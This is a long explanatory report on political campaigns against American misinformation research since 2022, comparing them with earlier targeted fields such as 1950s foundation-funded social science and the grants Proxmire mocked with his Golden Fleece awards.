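# Politically targeted research fields and what they show about the attacks on misinformation research

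## The attacks on misinformation research and the earlier cases compared with them

Misinformation research is the study of false or misleading claims, how they spread and what corrects them. Psychologists, political scientists, computer scientists and public health researchers work on it, using different methods. Some run experiments, such as "inoculation" studies, in which psychologists explain to people how a misleading rhetorical trick works and then measure whether they recognise it better afterwards. One campaign of this sort showed short videos to 38 million people in Eastern Europe, as the misinformation researchers Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook report in The Conversation's *Disinformation campaigns are undermining democracy. Here's how we can fight back*. Others collect millions of social media posts to trace how a rumour spread. A few groups track false claims in real time,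 during an election or an epidemic, and alert officials, journalists or social media companies.

The first attacks were on the live tracking of misinformation, and their main target was the Election Integrity Partnership, which researchers at Stanford University and the University of Washington formed with two other organisations before the 2020 presidential election. Its members logged suspicious claims about voting, investigated them and reported some of the posts to Twitter, Facebook and other platforms. The platforms decided for themselves whether to label the posts, remove them or leave them up unchanged.

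### Subpoenas, lawsuits, grants and visas

The legal fight began in May 2022, when Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration for allegedly coercing platforms into removing lawful posts. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana largely sided with the states and barred many officials from pressing platforms over content, or from working with certain research groups to do so. An appeals court narrowed his order, and the Supreme Court overturned the rest in June 2024. The Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an injury traceable to the officials they were suing, and it did not decide whether the pressure on the platforms had been lawful.

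Congress became involved when Republicans took control of the House in January 2023. Jim Jordan of Ohio became chairman of the Judiciary Committee and of a new subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. In March the subcommittee held a hearing on the "Twitter files", internal documents about how the company had moderated right-wing accounts. A witness accused agencies and universities of belonging to a "Censorship Industrial Complex", and Jordan sent his first letters to universities the next day, ProPublica reported. He asked for their communications with the government and social media companies about content moderation, going back to January 2015, according to Inside Higher Ed. The letters were requests, and subpoenas, which legally require recipients to produce documents or testify, came later.

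By the summer, the recipients of letters and subpoenas included Stanford, Clemson, New York University, the University of Washington, think tanks such as the Atlantic Council, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Jordan's committee was one of at least three House committees investigating, according to Nature's *Disinformation researchers under investigation* (2023).

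Private plaintiffs also sued researchers. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, brought a class action against researchers and their institutions in May 2023. *Disinformation researchers lament 'chilling' US legal campaign* (Chopra, 2023) describes it as one of several suits running alongside the House inquiry. Elon Musk's company sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported a rise in hate speech on Twitter after Musk bought it, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024. Kate Starbird of the University of Washington had spent more than a decade studying how online falsehoods ruin the reputations of private people when, in 2023, she "crossed over from researcher to subject", as she wrote in *A Battle for Better Information* (2023).

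The committees published their conclusions in November 2023, with the Judiciary Committee's appearing in a staff report titled *The Weaponization of 'Disinformation' Pseudo-experts and Bureaucrats*. By then, Stanford officials were discussing whether the Election Integrity Partnership should shrink and stop communicating with X and Facebook, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project. In February 2024, Jordan subpoenaed the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that had provided some of the field's money and that funds much of American social and computer science. He said the agency had withheld the most important records, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024).

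In June 2024, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down the Stanford Internet Observatory, the university's half of the partnership. Its founding director had left, other staff were leaving, and the election work was over. Stanford denied that outside pressure had closed the centre. It said that work on child safety would continue and that the founding grants were about to run out. Both accounts may be true, since more than a year of subpoenas and lawsuits can make it harder to raise money for a centre. Jordan's subcommittee took credit for the closure. Fox News' *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'* (2024) listed the closing of "disinformation" research at universities among the subcommittee's wins.

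After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the executive branch took over the campaign. He signed an order against federal "censorship" on his first day. In April the NSF announced that it was terminating grants that did not fit its priorities, including those for research on misinformation and disinformation. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a visa policy aimed at foreigners the government considered "complicit in censoring Americans". *Amicus Briefs Say Trump Immigration Policy Chills Researchers' Speech* (Bhatti and Muchhal, 2026) describes reports that by December the government had told consular officers to search applicants' résumés and social media for fact-checking or content moderation work and to refuse visas on that basis. According to *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026), the government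 also extended the policy to lawful permanent residents, who now risked deportation. All four writers had worked at the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the researchers who sued over the policy in March 2026. A federal court suspended the policy that July while the case continues.

### The critics' charge and the researchers' reply

The critics' argument starts with the First Amendment, which restrains the government but not private companies. An official may not order Facebook to take down a lawful post, though Facebook is free to delete it. If officials pass their complaints to a university group and the group passes them to Facebook, the post may come down without an official order. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Green, Bishop Uncover New Evidence of DHS, Big Tech Collaborating* (2023), two Republican chairmen called this "censorship laundering"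 and based the charge on documents that the Stanford Internet Observatory had handed over. The critics add that the posts in question came mostly from conservatives, and that academics have no special authority to say which political claims are false.

The critics are right that the researchers talked to officials and platforms, and that the platforms acted on some of their reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to the subcommittee that the Biden administration had "pressured" Facebook. For some months in 2021, Facebook removed posts that called the coronavirus man-made, then dropped the rule once the origin of the virus looked like an open question. Anyone who polices falsehood while events are unfolding will make mistakes of that kind. But Zuckerberg's letter and Facebook's reversal concern the White House and the company, so they provide little evidence about academics.

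The researchers answer that they are private citizens and that the First Amendment protects their right to tell a company about a post that seems to break its rules. They also dispute critics' accusation that the partnership helped censor 22 million tweets. Its members collected that many tweets for analysis and flagged about 3,000 of them as possible violations of Twitter's rules.

The researchers say the political tilt reflects who shares false claims. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) studied what 208 million American Facebook users saw and found that most of the misinformation circulated in a part of the news system read almost exclusively by conservatives. This is good evidence, but it will not persuade determined critics, because the study counted as misinformation what Meta's fact-checkers had rated false, and the critics distrust the fact-checkers too.

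Some observers accept part of each case. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that has also criticised officials for labelling speech as misinformation, objected to the Stanford subpoena. In its *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying 'misinformation'*, the group acknowledged the committee's stated aim of learning whether the executive branch had coerced or colluded with companies, and warned that demands on academics would discourage research on controversial topics. It is consistent to believe that the White House put too much pressure on Facebook and that Congress should not have sought a professor's correspondence.

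At a hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer defended the visa policy by arguing that it concerned the conduct of the people affected rather than their speech, because they had worked for or with foreign governments. Radsch (2026), a member of the coalition that brought the suit, reports in *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio District Court* that the judge seemed sceptical.

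### How American research is paid for

Where a politician can apply pressure depends on how research is funded. The federal government pays for a little over half of the research at American universities. Besides the NSF, the relevant agencies are the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research and the study of health-related behaviour, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which fund public health research, including research on injuries.

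Every year, Congress passes appropriations laws that set how much each agency may spend. It can attach an appropriations rider, a clause that restricts what the money may be used for. A rider formally expires with the law that contains it, but Congress often copies it into the next one.

Congress does not usually pick individual projects. An agency invites proposals, researchers apply through their universities, and other specialists read and rank the applications in a process called peer review. NSF reviewers judge a proposal's intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its likely benefit to society. At the NIH, a panel of scientists scores the applications and an advisory council then goes over the results. Reviewers only advise. Agency officials make the awards, and for decades they mostly followed the rankings. An executive order of August 2025 instructed agencies not to defer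 routinely to reviewers and to have senior political appointees review awards.

The agency makes the grant to the university, usually for several years, but the terms allow the agency to end it early under some conditions. A project that has passed peer review can therefore still lose its funding, as some NSF projects did in April 2025.

Private foundations need no appropriation, and their own boards and staff choose what to support, so they can pay for work that Congress dislikes. The Stanford Internet Observatory started with a gift from the philanthropy of Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, and only later shared an NSF grant with the University of Washington. But Congress can still rewrite the tax exemption that foundations depend on, and a committee can subpoena them like anyone else. Outsiders can also use state freedom of information laws to demand the emails of researchers at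 public universities, whoever funds them.

### Chilling effect and recovery

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful work or speech because they fear the consequences. No law has banned misinformation research, but Tagliasacchi and Snyder write that after the visa policy some noncitizen researchers halted or narrowed their projects and others stopped speaking publicly about their findings. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2023) had made a similar claim about Jordan's inquiry in *Misinformation and the epistemic integrity of democracy*, writing that several prominent researchers had cut back their public engagements.

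Such effects are hard to measure. Grant databases don't record studies that nobody proposed, and much of the evidence comes from the people under attack, who have reason to stress the damage. In Times Higher Education's *'Chilling effect' as misinformation research comes under attack*, however, academics disputed that the campaign had silenced them and said they were continuing their studies. Both accounts are probably accurate, since a tenured professor can keep publishing while her university drops live election monitoring and her graduate students choose another subject.

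In this report, a field has recovered when its funding, number of new entrants and output have all returned to at least their levels before the attack. Funding alone is too weak a test, because a field can regain its budget long after the people who would have spent it have left. The definition is still lenient toward fields that were growing quickly when they were attacked, since they may return to their old levels and remain far below where they would otherwise have been.

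### The earlier cases

The comparison with earlier campaigns had appeared in print by July 2023. Rebekah Tromble, who directs an institute at George Washington University that studies disinformation, told Nature that "we have seen this playbook before" and pointed to the lawsuits and information requests against climate scientists. That October, Lewandowsky and colleagues described a common pattern for discrediting scientists, with examples from tobacco, climate and COVID-19, and called misinformation researchers its most recent target. Nieman Lab's *How big a threat does misinformation pose to democracy?* (2023) quotes their examples at length: the tobacco industry organised complaints to universities, and opponents of climate science picked incriminating-sounding phrases from emails stolen in 2009.

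Lewandowsky had been collecting such parallels for years. He wrote *The Subterranean War on Science* (Association for Psychological Science, 2013) with the climate scientist Michael Mann and three others. The five worked on subjects as different as past temperatures, smoking and human memory, and were struck by how similar the attacks on them had been. In a passage that Skeptical Science reproduces, Mann quotes newspapers that called his treatment an "inquisition" and a "witch hunt". Mann's later book with the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez is limited to climate and vaccines, according to a review in Lawfare, so his remarks support the comparison with misinformation research only indirectly.

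Nearly everyone who has drawn the comparison belongs to a field under attack. They may still be right, but their involvement is a reason to look at the earlier cases one by one and to include some they seldom mention. Here, a research field is politically targeted if officials or organised interests act against its funding, people or records because of what it studies or finds. Six American cases fit this definition.

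| Field | Main years | Attacker | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science with foundation support | 1952–1954 | Two House select committees | Investigating the funders |
| Behavioural and political science | 1975–2014 | Senators William Proxmire and Tom Coburn, among others | Ridiculing grants, then restricting them by law |
| Sexual behaviour and HIV | 2003 | The Traditional Values Coalition and members of Congress | Listing grants for scrutiny |
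| Secondhand smoke | 1990s | The tobacco industry | Disputing the standard of evidence |
| Gun violence | 1996–2019 | The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress | A budget cut and an appropriations rider |
| Climate science | 2005–2014 | Members of Congress, Virginia's attorney general and a private legal group | Demanding emails and data |

The years given cover the episodes that best show each instrument, but the hostility often lasted longer. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Perspectives of Scientists Who Become Targets* (2017), for example, puts Mann's harassment at 20 years. Attackers also combined instruments. Virginia's attorney general pursued Mann's records with a civil investigative demand, a subpoena-like order he could issue before filing a lawsuit, while the private group sought many of the same emails through a public records request.

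## Investigating funders: congressional committees and social science in the 1950s

Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated American foundations between 1952 and 1954, and much of the dispute was about social science. Politicians can change a field without banning anything by questioning its funders instead of its researchers, because no researcher has a right to next year's grant. Foundation officers then have to answer questionnaires, prepare testimony and defend old grants in public, knowing that Congress can rewrite the foundations' tax exemption. When a controversial project comes up for renewal, they can let it lapse without giving a reason. Other researchers see which subjects lose their funding and may choose different ones.

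### The Cox Committee

The House created the first committee in April 1952 under Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat who had accused educational organisations of using their wealth for "subversive" ends. Its members were to investigate foundations and similar organisations that paid no federal income tax and find out which of them supported "un-American and subversive activities" or purposes "not in the interest or tradition of the United States", a phrase that could cover almost any unwelcome study.

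The committee had less than six months. Its staff sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations and interviewed over 200 people, and its members heard about 40 witnesses. Cox died on 24 December 1952, a week before the deadline.

The *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953) largely cleared the foundations. The committee believed that the Communist Party had tried to infiltrate them and had captured a few small ones, and that some grants had gone to communists. It mentioned Alger Hiss, the former diplomat at the centre of a famous espionage case, who had been president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. But it judged that "on balance the record of the foundations is good". The complaint it had heard most often was that foundations backed people and projects that discredited capitalism and favoured socialism. The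 committee concluded that the testimony did not support this complaint, and remarked that many citizens confused the "social" in social science with "socialism". It also noted that in 1915 the usual fear had been that foundations would serve the rich.

Even so, a foundation officer could find reasons for caution in the report. The members wanted "meticulous screening" of scholars who studied Russia, and said the same reasoning applied to new fields of social science. They had also counted the suspect fellows of the Guggenheim Foundation, which funds individuals directly. Government agencies had mentioned 40 of them unfavourably, and another 41 had ten or more "citations" each. That is about 4 per cent of some 2,000 fellows, among them three Nobel Prize winners. The committee observed that foundations were safer giving to institutions, whose politics were easier to check.

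### The Reece Committee

B. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican, signed the Cox report but added a note saying that the committee had run out of time and the next Congress might continue the work. Republicans controlled that Congress, and Reece became chairman of a new committee. His research director, Norman Dodd, complained that the Cox inquiry had accepted the foundations' excuses and never asked why they did not support projects "of a pro-American type", The Harvard Crimson reported. Reece argued that Congress had a duty to look into the conduct of tax-exempt institutions because taxpayers made sacrifices for them. This is a reasonable argument for an inquiry, but Reece had also announced at the outset that there was evidence of "a diabolical conspiracy", according to Time.

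The theory behind the inquiry was partly about money. Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie gave large sums to intermediaries such as the Social Science Research Council, which distributed them to scholars. On this view, a small network of officials could decide which kinds of scholarship prospered. Wormser, who had been the committee's counsel, defended its interest in these "secondary distributors" in *Foundations* (1958). The theory was also about the content of the research. Bryn Mawr College's *The Dodd Report* quotes Dodd as writing that the specialists whom foundations supported cared about producing "empirical data" and very little about principles or their truth. He held the foundations responsible for a "revolution" in American life that had begun in the early 1930s.

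The claim about money, which resembles present-day claims about donor networks in AI, had some basis. Ford alone spent around $24 million on the behavioural sciences between 1951 and 1957, according to Hauptmann's *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, and sums like that can shape a young discipline. The Cox Committee had asked whether foundations were moving the "center of gravity" of colleges outside them, but felt it knew too little to answer. That question deserved careful study. But evidence that foundations influenced social science would not show that they were promoting socialism. Dean Rusk, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, pointed out in a sworn reply that Dodd's account of the 1930s left out the Great Depression and two world wars, as Time reported in *We Pay Our Way*.

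The hearings opened on 10 May 1954. Witnesses hostile to the foundations testified in full, and one attacked Kinsey's research on sex as a danger to American morals. Pendleton Herring, president of the Social Science Research Council, then began the foundations' defense, but the committee cut him off midway and ended the public testimony. Reece let the foundations file written statements and suggested that this spared them an embarrassing cross-examination. His staff apparently ignored the statements when drafting the report.

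Three of the five members, all Republicans, signed the 432-page report that December. The Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, notes that it came out 18 days after the Senate condemned Joseph McCarthy for the way he hunted communists. Two of the three, Reece and Angier Goodwin, had signed the favourable Cox report less than two years earlier. The Democrats, Wayne Hays and Gracie Pfost, wrote an angry dissent comparing the majority's conclusions to "the theme of doom in a tragic opera".

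### Kinsey, and the harder case of Ford

The foundations kept their tax exemption, so the investigations could have affected research only through what the foundations chose to fund. The best-known example is Alfred Kinsey, a zoologist at Indiana University who interviewed thousands of Americans about their sex lives. The Rockefeller Foundation funded his work through a committee of the National Research Council. The grants grew from $1,600 in 1941 to $40,000 a year by 1947, according to a history by the Rockefeller Archive Center.

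Kinsey's first book, on men, became a bestseller in 1948. Clergymen denounced it, but the foundation's trustees took this calmly, and one wrote that the outcry was smaller than he had expected. Scientific criticism troubled them more. Kinsey relied on volunteers, who were mostly white and college-educated, and when the foundation sent statisticians to Indiana, he rejected their advice to use smaller, more representative samples. The book's royalties were also far larger than the grants. In December 1948 Alan Gregg, the foundation's director of medical sciences and Kinsey's main supporter there, noted how unusual this was, and later proposed gradually reducing the foundation's support. Kinsey replied that the public would read a withdrawal as "a vote of no confidence in the research". In 1949 the board renewed the support for three years, on condition that the royalties went back into the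 research.

Kinsey published his second book, on women, in 1953, and the Reece inquiry used it as evidence that Rockefeller money was weakening American morality. The Rockefeller Foundation stopped funding sex research in 1954. Kinsey looked for other backers. He died two years later, leaving much of his research unpublished.

The committee most likely made it harder for the foundation to continue a grant that already had opponents inside the foundation. The timing fits congressional pressure, but by 1954 Gregg had been promoted and no longer oversaw the grant. His successor in that role, Warren Weaver, had always opposed it, or at least opposed it vehemently by then, and the argument about royalties was five years old. The Archive Center gives both weariness with controversy and Kinsey's commercial success as reasons. It holds the foundation's own records, which strengthens its account,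 though officials who gave way to pressure may not have written that down.

Rockefeller officers stood by some of the researchers they funded. In 1950 a newspaper columnist attacked Walter Gellhorn, a Columbia law professor working on a Rockefeller-supported study of civil liberties. Joseph Willits, who ran the social science division, told Gellhorn that "only poor work or dishonest work embarrassed the Foundation", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation and Civil Liberties During the Early Cold War*. Willits recorded this in a memorandum in June 1954, during the Reece hearings. By then Kinsey had no defender in a comparable position at the foundation.

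Evidence that the committees made Ford more cautious is much weaker. Dodd attacked the foundation for its "dubious staff", and Wormser later claimed, in a passage reproduced by Philanthropy Daily, that the inquiry led to "major changes in personnel and in operating principles" among foundations. Wormser had a strong motive to think that his committee had mattered. Ford's Behavioral Sciences Program kept spending through both investigations and for three years afterwards. Ford also chose the label "behavioral", which sounded less political than "social", in 1951, before the House authorised either committee. Ford's officers may have avoided particular subjects out of fear, but the program's dates are not evidence that they did.

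### *The Academic Mind*

Chilling effects can also appear outside grantmaking. Robert Hutchins, the president of the Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties organisation that Ford had set up, wrote in 1954 that the entire American teaching profession was "now intimidated". The Fund paid for a survey to test his claim. Its 155 interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges in the spring of 1955, at a reported cost of $165,000 (Tiede, 2022, *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind*). The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens published the results in 1958 as *The Academic Mind*.

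They measured worry and caution separately. Professors counted as worried if they agreed with more than one of six statements, for example that a student might pass on a warped version of their political views. They counted as cautious if they had taken at least two of five precautions, such as toning down something they had written or keeping students away from controversial reading. The sociologist Guy Swanson reported in The Michigan Daily's *A New Study Shows What Happened* (1959) that 47 per cent were worried and 22 per cent were cautious. Seventeen per cent were both, and 48 per cent were neither.

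Lazarsfeld and Thielens also collected 990 incidents in which someone had threatened a teacher's career for reasons other than incompetence. More than half concerned the teacher's politics. The college dismissed the teacher in 18 per cent of all incidents, and the teacher resigned under pressure in another 4 per cent.

There was no earlier survey to compare these numbers with, and two eminent reviewers disagreed about whether the book supported Hutchins. Tiede thinks Lazarsfeld had expected more apprehension. Later surveys found higher figures. Neil Gross, a sociologist then at Harvard, found that about a third of social scientists felt their academic freedom was under threat, compared with a fifth in 1955, according to History News Network's *Sociologists more worried today about academic freedom than in McCarthy era*. In 1955, 9 per cent said they had toned down their writing for fear of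 controversy. FIRE recently put the figure for faculty at 35 per cent, according to *The Scared Professors*, an opinion piece in New Geography.

These comparisons are rough because the surveys sampled different groups of professors, the dangers were different, and Lazarsfeld's interviewers spoke only to people who still had jobs. The 9 per cent is probably the best single number here because it concerns what scholars wrote rather than how they felt, though it does not cover studies that nobody began.

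The survey cannot isolate the effect of the two House committees either. Swanson stressed in the second part of his review, *Anxieties Among the Educators* (1959), that nobody could tell how much of the caution came from McCarthyism and how much from local politics. Lazarsfeld knew who had made the charge in 743 of the incidents, and government committees of every kind accounted for about a fifth of those charges. The other accusers included colleagues, students, alumni, newspapers and the colleges' own administrators. *Too many compromises* documents from declassified files that the FBI was also watching social researchers.

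### Universities and the professors' association

Caution was lowest, at 19 per cent, among professors in the top of four college quality groups, and highest, at 27 per cent, in the second. This was unexpected, because professors at better colleges tended to be more tolerant of radicals, and tolerant professors were more apprehensive. Samuel Stouffer, a Harvard sociologist who advised the project, suggested that administrators at the top colleges did more to protect their staff. He had some experience of this, since Harvard had kept him on after the government threatened his security clearance.

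Lazarsfeld and Thielens adopted this plausible explanation, but they never measured how administrators behaved. They charted what administrators' failings would have to look like to explain the other results. Lazarsfeld later said he should have studied the administrators in the first place. The historian Ellen Schrecker is much more critical of the universities. In *Protecting the Myth of the Ivory Tower*, she rejects the idea that the academic community protected its members, citing the dismissals and an academic blacklist.

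The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) did little in public. Shortly before the worst years, it had declared that Communist Party membership was not in itself a ground for dismissal, but between 1950 and 1955, when most of the political dismissals took place, it published no investigations and censured no administration. Historians have usually blamed timid leaders. Tiede went back to the survey data and found that 40.0 per cent of the AAUP members in the sample would have dismissed an admitted communist, 40.3 per cent would not, and the rest were undecided or would not say. If the sample was typical, about 60 per cent of members would have been opposed to leaders who wanted to fight, or uncommitted.

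### The National Science Foundation's early caution

Meanwhile, the government was becoming a patron of social science, though a cautious one from the beginning. The 1950 law that created the NSF did not mention the social sciences, only "other sciences", according to the historian Mark Solovey's *Social Science for What?* (2020). Advocates lobbied successfully for their inclusion by arguing that they were a young branch of one unified science. Harry Alpert, the sociologist who ran the NSF's social science work in the McCarthy era, kept to that argument. His successor called the approach "underdogging", which meant allying a weak cause with stronger ones, in this case physics and biology, according to a 2021 review of Solovey's book in *History of the Human Sciences*.

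Solovey writes that in practice the NSF took natural science as its standard and funded only what it called "hard-core" social research. Work could qualify if it resembled natural science, but had little chance if its purpose was obviously political. Alpert thought the arrangement was worthwhile. He wrote in 1960 that a broad scientific label gave the social sciences "a protection and nourishment" that they lacked when they stood "naked and alone" (quoted on New Books Network's page on *Social Science for What?*).

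The House committees cannot have started the NSF's caution about social science, because the vague wording of the law came two years before Cox's inquiry. Some politicians and some of the NSF's own leaders already considered social science biased and subjective, according to the University of Toronto, where Solovey teaches. In the Reece inquiry, Dodd complained that social scientists collected too much data and cared too little about principles, so Alpert is unlikely to have chosen strictly empirical research to please him. Alpert's strategy makes more sense as an answer to natural scientists who doubted that his field was a science. McCarthyism probably made the strategy harder to abandon, since anyone who proposed a bolder program in 1954 would have had to defend it to Congress.

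## Ridiculing and defunding grants: from the Golden Fleece Awards to the Coburn amendment

Harry Alpert had hoped that the label of science would protect social research at the NSF. In March 1975 Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, objected to an NSF grant for a study of romantic love, partly on the grounds that nobody could argue "that falling in love is a science". Legislators have used versions of this argument ever since.

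These attacks usually start with a grant's title. A legislator's staff look for one that sounds trivial, sometimes after a tip from inside the agency that funded the grant. They publicize the grant and its cost as an example of waste, without mentioning the question behind the study. Often the attack stops there, but if the story catches on, the legislator or an ally can offer an amendment to a spending bill to cancel the grant or close the program it came from. Researchers are at a disadvantage because they have to explain a theory to people who have already heard the study mocked, while the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the field.

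### The grant on romantic love

Ellen Berscheid, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, had an $84,000 grant for the study. Proxmire made it the first winner of his "Golden Fleece", a monthly award for wasteful spending. According to an excerpt from Jonathan Kasparek's *Proxmire* (2019), the senator complained about the money but also said he didn't want the answer, because Americans would rather leave love a mystery. Berscheid replied that the study was part of a project on psychological dependence and attraction, which she had begun in 1972 and which therapists could use.

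Proxmire then criticised a similar grant of $224,000 to the University of Wisconsin. Elaine Walster, who later published as Elaine Hatfield, had worked there for years on "equity theory", the idea that people judge a relationship partly by whether each side gets a fair return on what it puts in. The press release did not mention that the research tested a theory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Golden Fleece Award*, she recalls "a tiny grant" from the NSF to find out how much fairness matters in romance.

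Proxmire had made a better argument shortly before, when he attacked a $342,000 federal contract for a study of students' sex lives. He pointed out that a former official of the funding institute had received the contract without competition, for nearly $100,000 more than requested. The institute denied most of this, according to Time's *The Sexes*, but these were factual claims that someone could check. Berscheid could offer no fact about her research that would satisfy Proxmire, because he did not want the answer it sought.

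Wisconsin's Faculty Senate drew much the same distinction. It said Proxmire should press the NSF to improve its policies and review criteria if he thought some projects were wasteful, and that attacking single projects through the mass media threatened freedom of inquiry. Proxmire kept giving the awards, though Kasparek writes that he conceded the point and worked with the NSF on its procedures.

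Berscheid and Hatfield received threatening letters and phone calls. Both believe that the stigma cost them federal funding, and they blame the press as much as Proxmire, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Hatfield has also said that she never got another government grant, UW-Madison reported. But her *Curriculum Vita* lists at least two later ones, $3,925 from the NIH in 1979 and $29,000 from the National Institute of Mental Health in 1982, the second with a Wisconsin colleague as the official recipient. So her claim is not literally true, although these are small sums for a leading researcher. It is harder to say whether the Golden Fleece Award caused the lack of funding, since most applicants for federal grants fail.

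Proxmire gave out 168 awards between 1975 and 1988, according to *Throwback Thursday* (Andrzejewski, 2022). Many had nothing to do with research. The Army won one for spending $6,000 on instructions for buying Worcestershire sauce, and the Senate won another for its new office building. The title of the Association for Psychological Science's *A Miser, Not an Ideologue* seems a fair description of him. He was mostly looking for waste, and social science grants had titles that were easy to ridicule. The love award still fits the definition of political targeting used here, because he objected to the subject as well as the cost.

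### The Bauman amendment

A month after the first award, the House went much further than Proxmire's press releases. It approved a proposal by Robert Bauman, a Maryland Republican, to require congressional approval for each NSF grant. Science News' *House Orders Monthly Review of NSF* (1975) reported the decision. The proposal would have let Congress stop any project it disliked after peer reviewers had recommended it.

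Bauman's main concern was a school curriculum called "Man: A Course of Study", which the NSF had paid for and which taught children about animal behaviour and the lives of Inuit hunters. John Conlan, an Arizona Republican, also attacked it. In July a House subcommittee held six days of hearings on how the NSF chose its projects. According to *Golden Fleece 2.0?* (2014), nearly everyone there agreed that peer review was the best method. Conlan complained that the NSF used too little of it and left too much to its own staff. Proxmire was the exception, and objected to peer review itself.

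The NSF made use of this agreement. It gave referees' reports more weight in its decisions and set up an audit office to check that its staff took them seriously. Its director, Guyford Stever, then argued that expert review was the only sound way to choose projects and that further scrutiny by members of Congress would add nothing. According to *The High Quality Research Act* (2013), the strategy worked. Bauman's veto did not become law. According to the summary in Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 364*, the bill that the House finally approved on 1 August, by 321 votes to 79, put a new condition on grants for developing school science courses.

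The historian Melinda Baldwin (2018) argues that disputes like this one, between scientists who wanted autonomy and politicians who wanted accountability, did a good deal to establish the belief that peer review is central to science. If she is right, the 1975 attack strengthened peer review, which later politicians would have to get around. The NSF had also committed itself to a defense that works only while Congress agrees that experts should choose which research to fund.

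### *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*

Proxmire's second award, in April 1975, went to three agencies that had funded the work of Ronald Hutchinson, who directed research at a state mental hospital in Michigan. Hutchinson studied how animals clench their jaws under stress because he wanted an objective measure of aggression. NASA and the Navy were interested because they had to keep people in close quarters for long periods, in space and under the sea.

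Proxmire put the cost at over $500,000 and said that Hutchinson had "made a fortune from his monkeys". Before the release went out, Proxmire's assistant Morton Schwartz telephoned Hutchinson, who protested that the summary was inaccurate and incomplete, but Schwartz thought it was fair. Proxmire's office sent the release to 275 members of the news media and repeated the substance in a newsletter to about 100,000 people.

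Schwartz, who worked for Proxmire, also telephoned several of the agencies afterwards. He testified that he had only discussed the research with them, while Hutchinson maintained that the calls were meant to end his grants. Over the next two years Hutchinson's funders withdrew one after another, according to Irion, in *What Proxmire's Golden Fleece Did For—And To—Science*. In February 1976 Proxmire told his newsletter readers that the agencies had dropped all the studies, and added, "No more monkey business." He was pleased with the result, which had not required an amendment.

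Hutchinson sued both men for libel. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in either chamber, and the lower courts extended this protection to the press release. They also ruled that Hutchinson was a public figure. A public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

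The Supreme Court rejected both rulings in June 1979. In the majority opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger (1979) reasoned from the clause's purpose of keeping the legislature independent. A speech in the Senate would be wholly immune, and committee reports are also protected, because both are part of how Congress deliberates. A press release mostly tells outsiders what one member thinks. Proxmire had testified that his colleagues rarely read the Congressional Record and would notice a statement only if someone handed them a release. Burger was willing to assume that releases influence votes, but held that this did not protect them because they were not "essential to the deliberations of the Senate".

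The lower courts had called Hutchinson a public figure because he had sought public money, local newspapers had reported his grants, and the press had printed his reply to the award. Burger answered that this reasoning would make anyone with a public research grant a public figure. Hutchinson wrote for a small circle of specialists and had not joined any public controversy before April 1975. He gained access to the press only after the alleged libel, and people accused of defamation cannot create their own defense by making the plaintiff a public figure.

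In a footnote about the calls to the agencies, Burger wrote that the clause does not protect attempts to influence how an executive agency behaves, whatever protection it may give to calls that merely seek information. Justice Potter Stewart declined to join the footnote because he considered calls to agencies a routine part of oversight. Justice William Brennan dissented from the whole decision because he thought that criticising unnecessary spending was part of a legislator's job, regardless of the form the criticism took.

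The Court did not decide whether Proxmire had libelled anyone, and the two sides settled in March 1980. Proxmire paid $10,000 plus $5,132 in court costs. According to The Michigan Daily's *Golden Fleece award bites back* (1980), he told the Senate that some of his statements "may be subject to an interpretation different from the one I intended", wording that Hutchinson had approved in advance. The Senate had paid nearly $125,000 for his defense, and Senator Barry Goldwater had remarked on the irony of using federal money to defend a man who attacked people for taking federal money. Proxmire gradually repaid the Senate, starting with the royalties from a book about the awards.

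The case led Proxmire to avoid naming people in later awards and to have a staff member with a law degree read each one before its release. Hutchinson received a small payment but nothing that would restore his grants. Libel law protects a field even less than a person, because a senator can mock a study's title and the agency that funded it without saying anything false about anyone. In 1988 Proxmire could still give an award for research on the sexual behaviour of Japanese quail.

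### From single grants to a whole discipline

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget for the social and behavioural sciences as a whole, under a plan associated with David Stockman, the budget director. The appropriations committees rejected the cuts, but the chairman of the Senate subcommittee added a statement to its report that the "central core" of the NSF's program should be work such as mathematics and the physical sciences. Lawmakers were still using this kind of language 30 years later, according to the website Social Science Space.

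Attacks on individual grants also continued. In 2007, two House Republicans, Scott Garrett and John Campbell, tried to cancel grants that had already passed peer review. Campbell said the projects might be fine academic studies, but doubted that they deserved taxpayers' money in a time of deficits. According to the American Institute of Physics, Brian Baird, a Democrat from Washington State, asked whether members of Congress should intervene in peer review after a "cursory evaluation of the abstracts". He also wondered whether Campbell had examined chemistry and physics grants in the same way.

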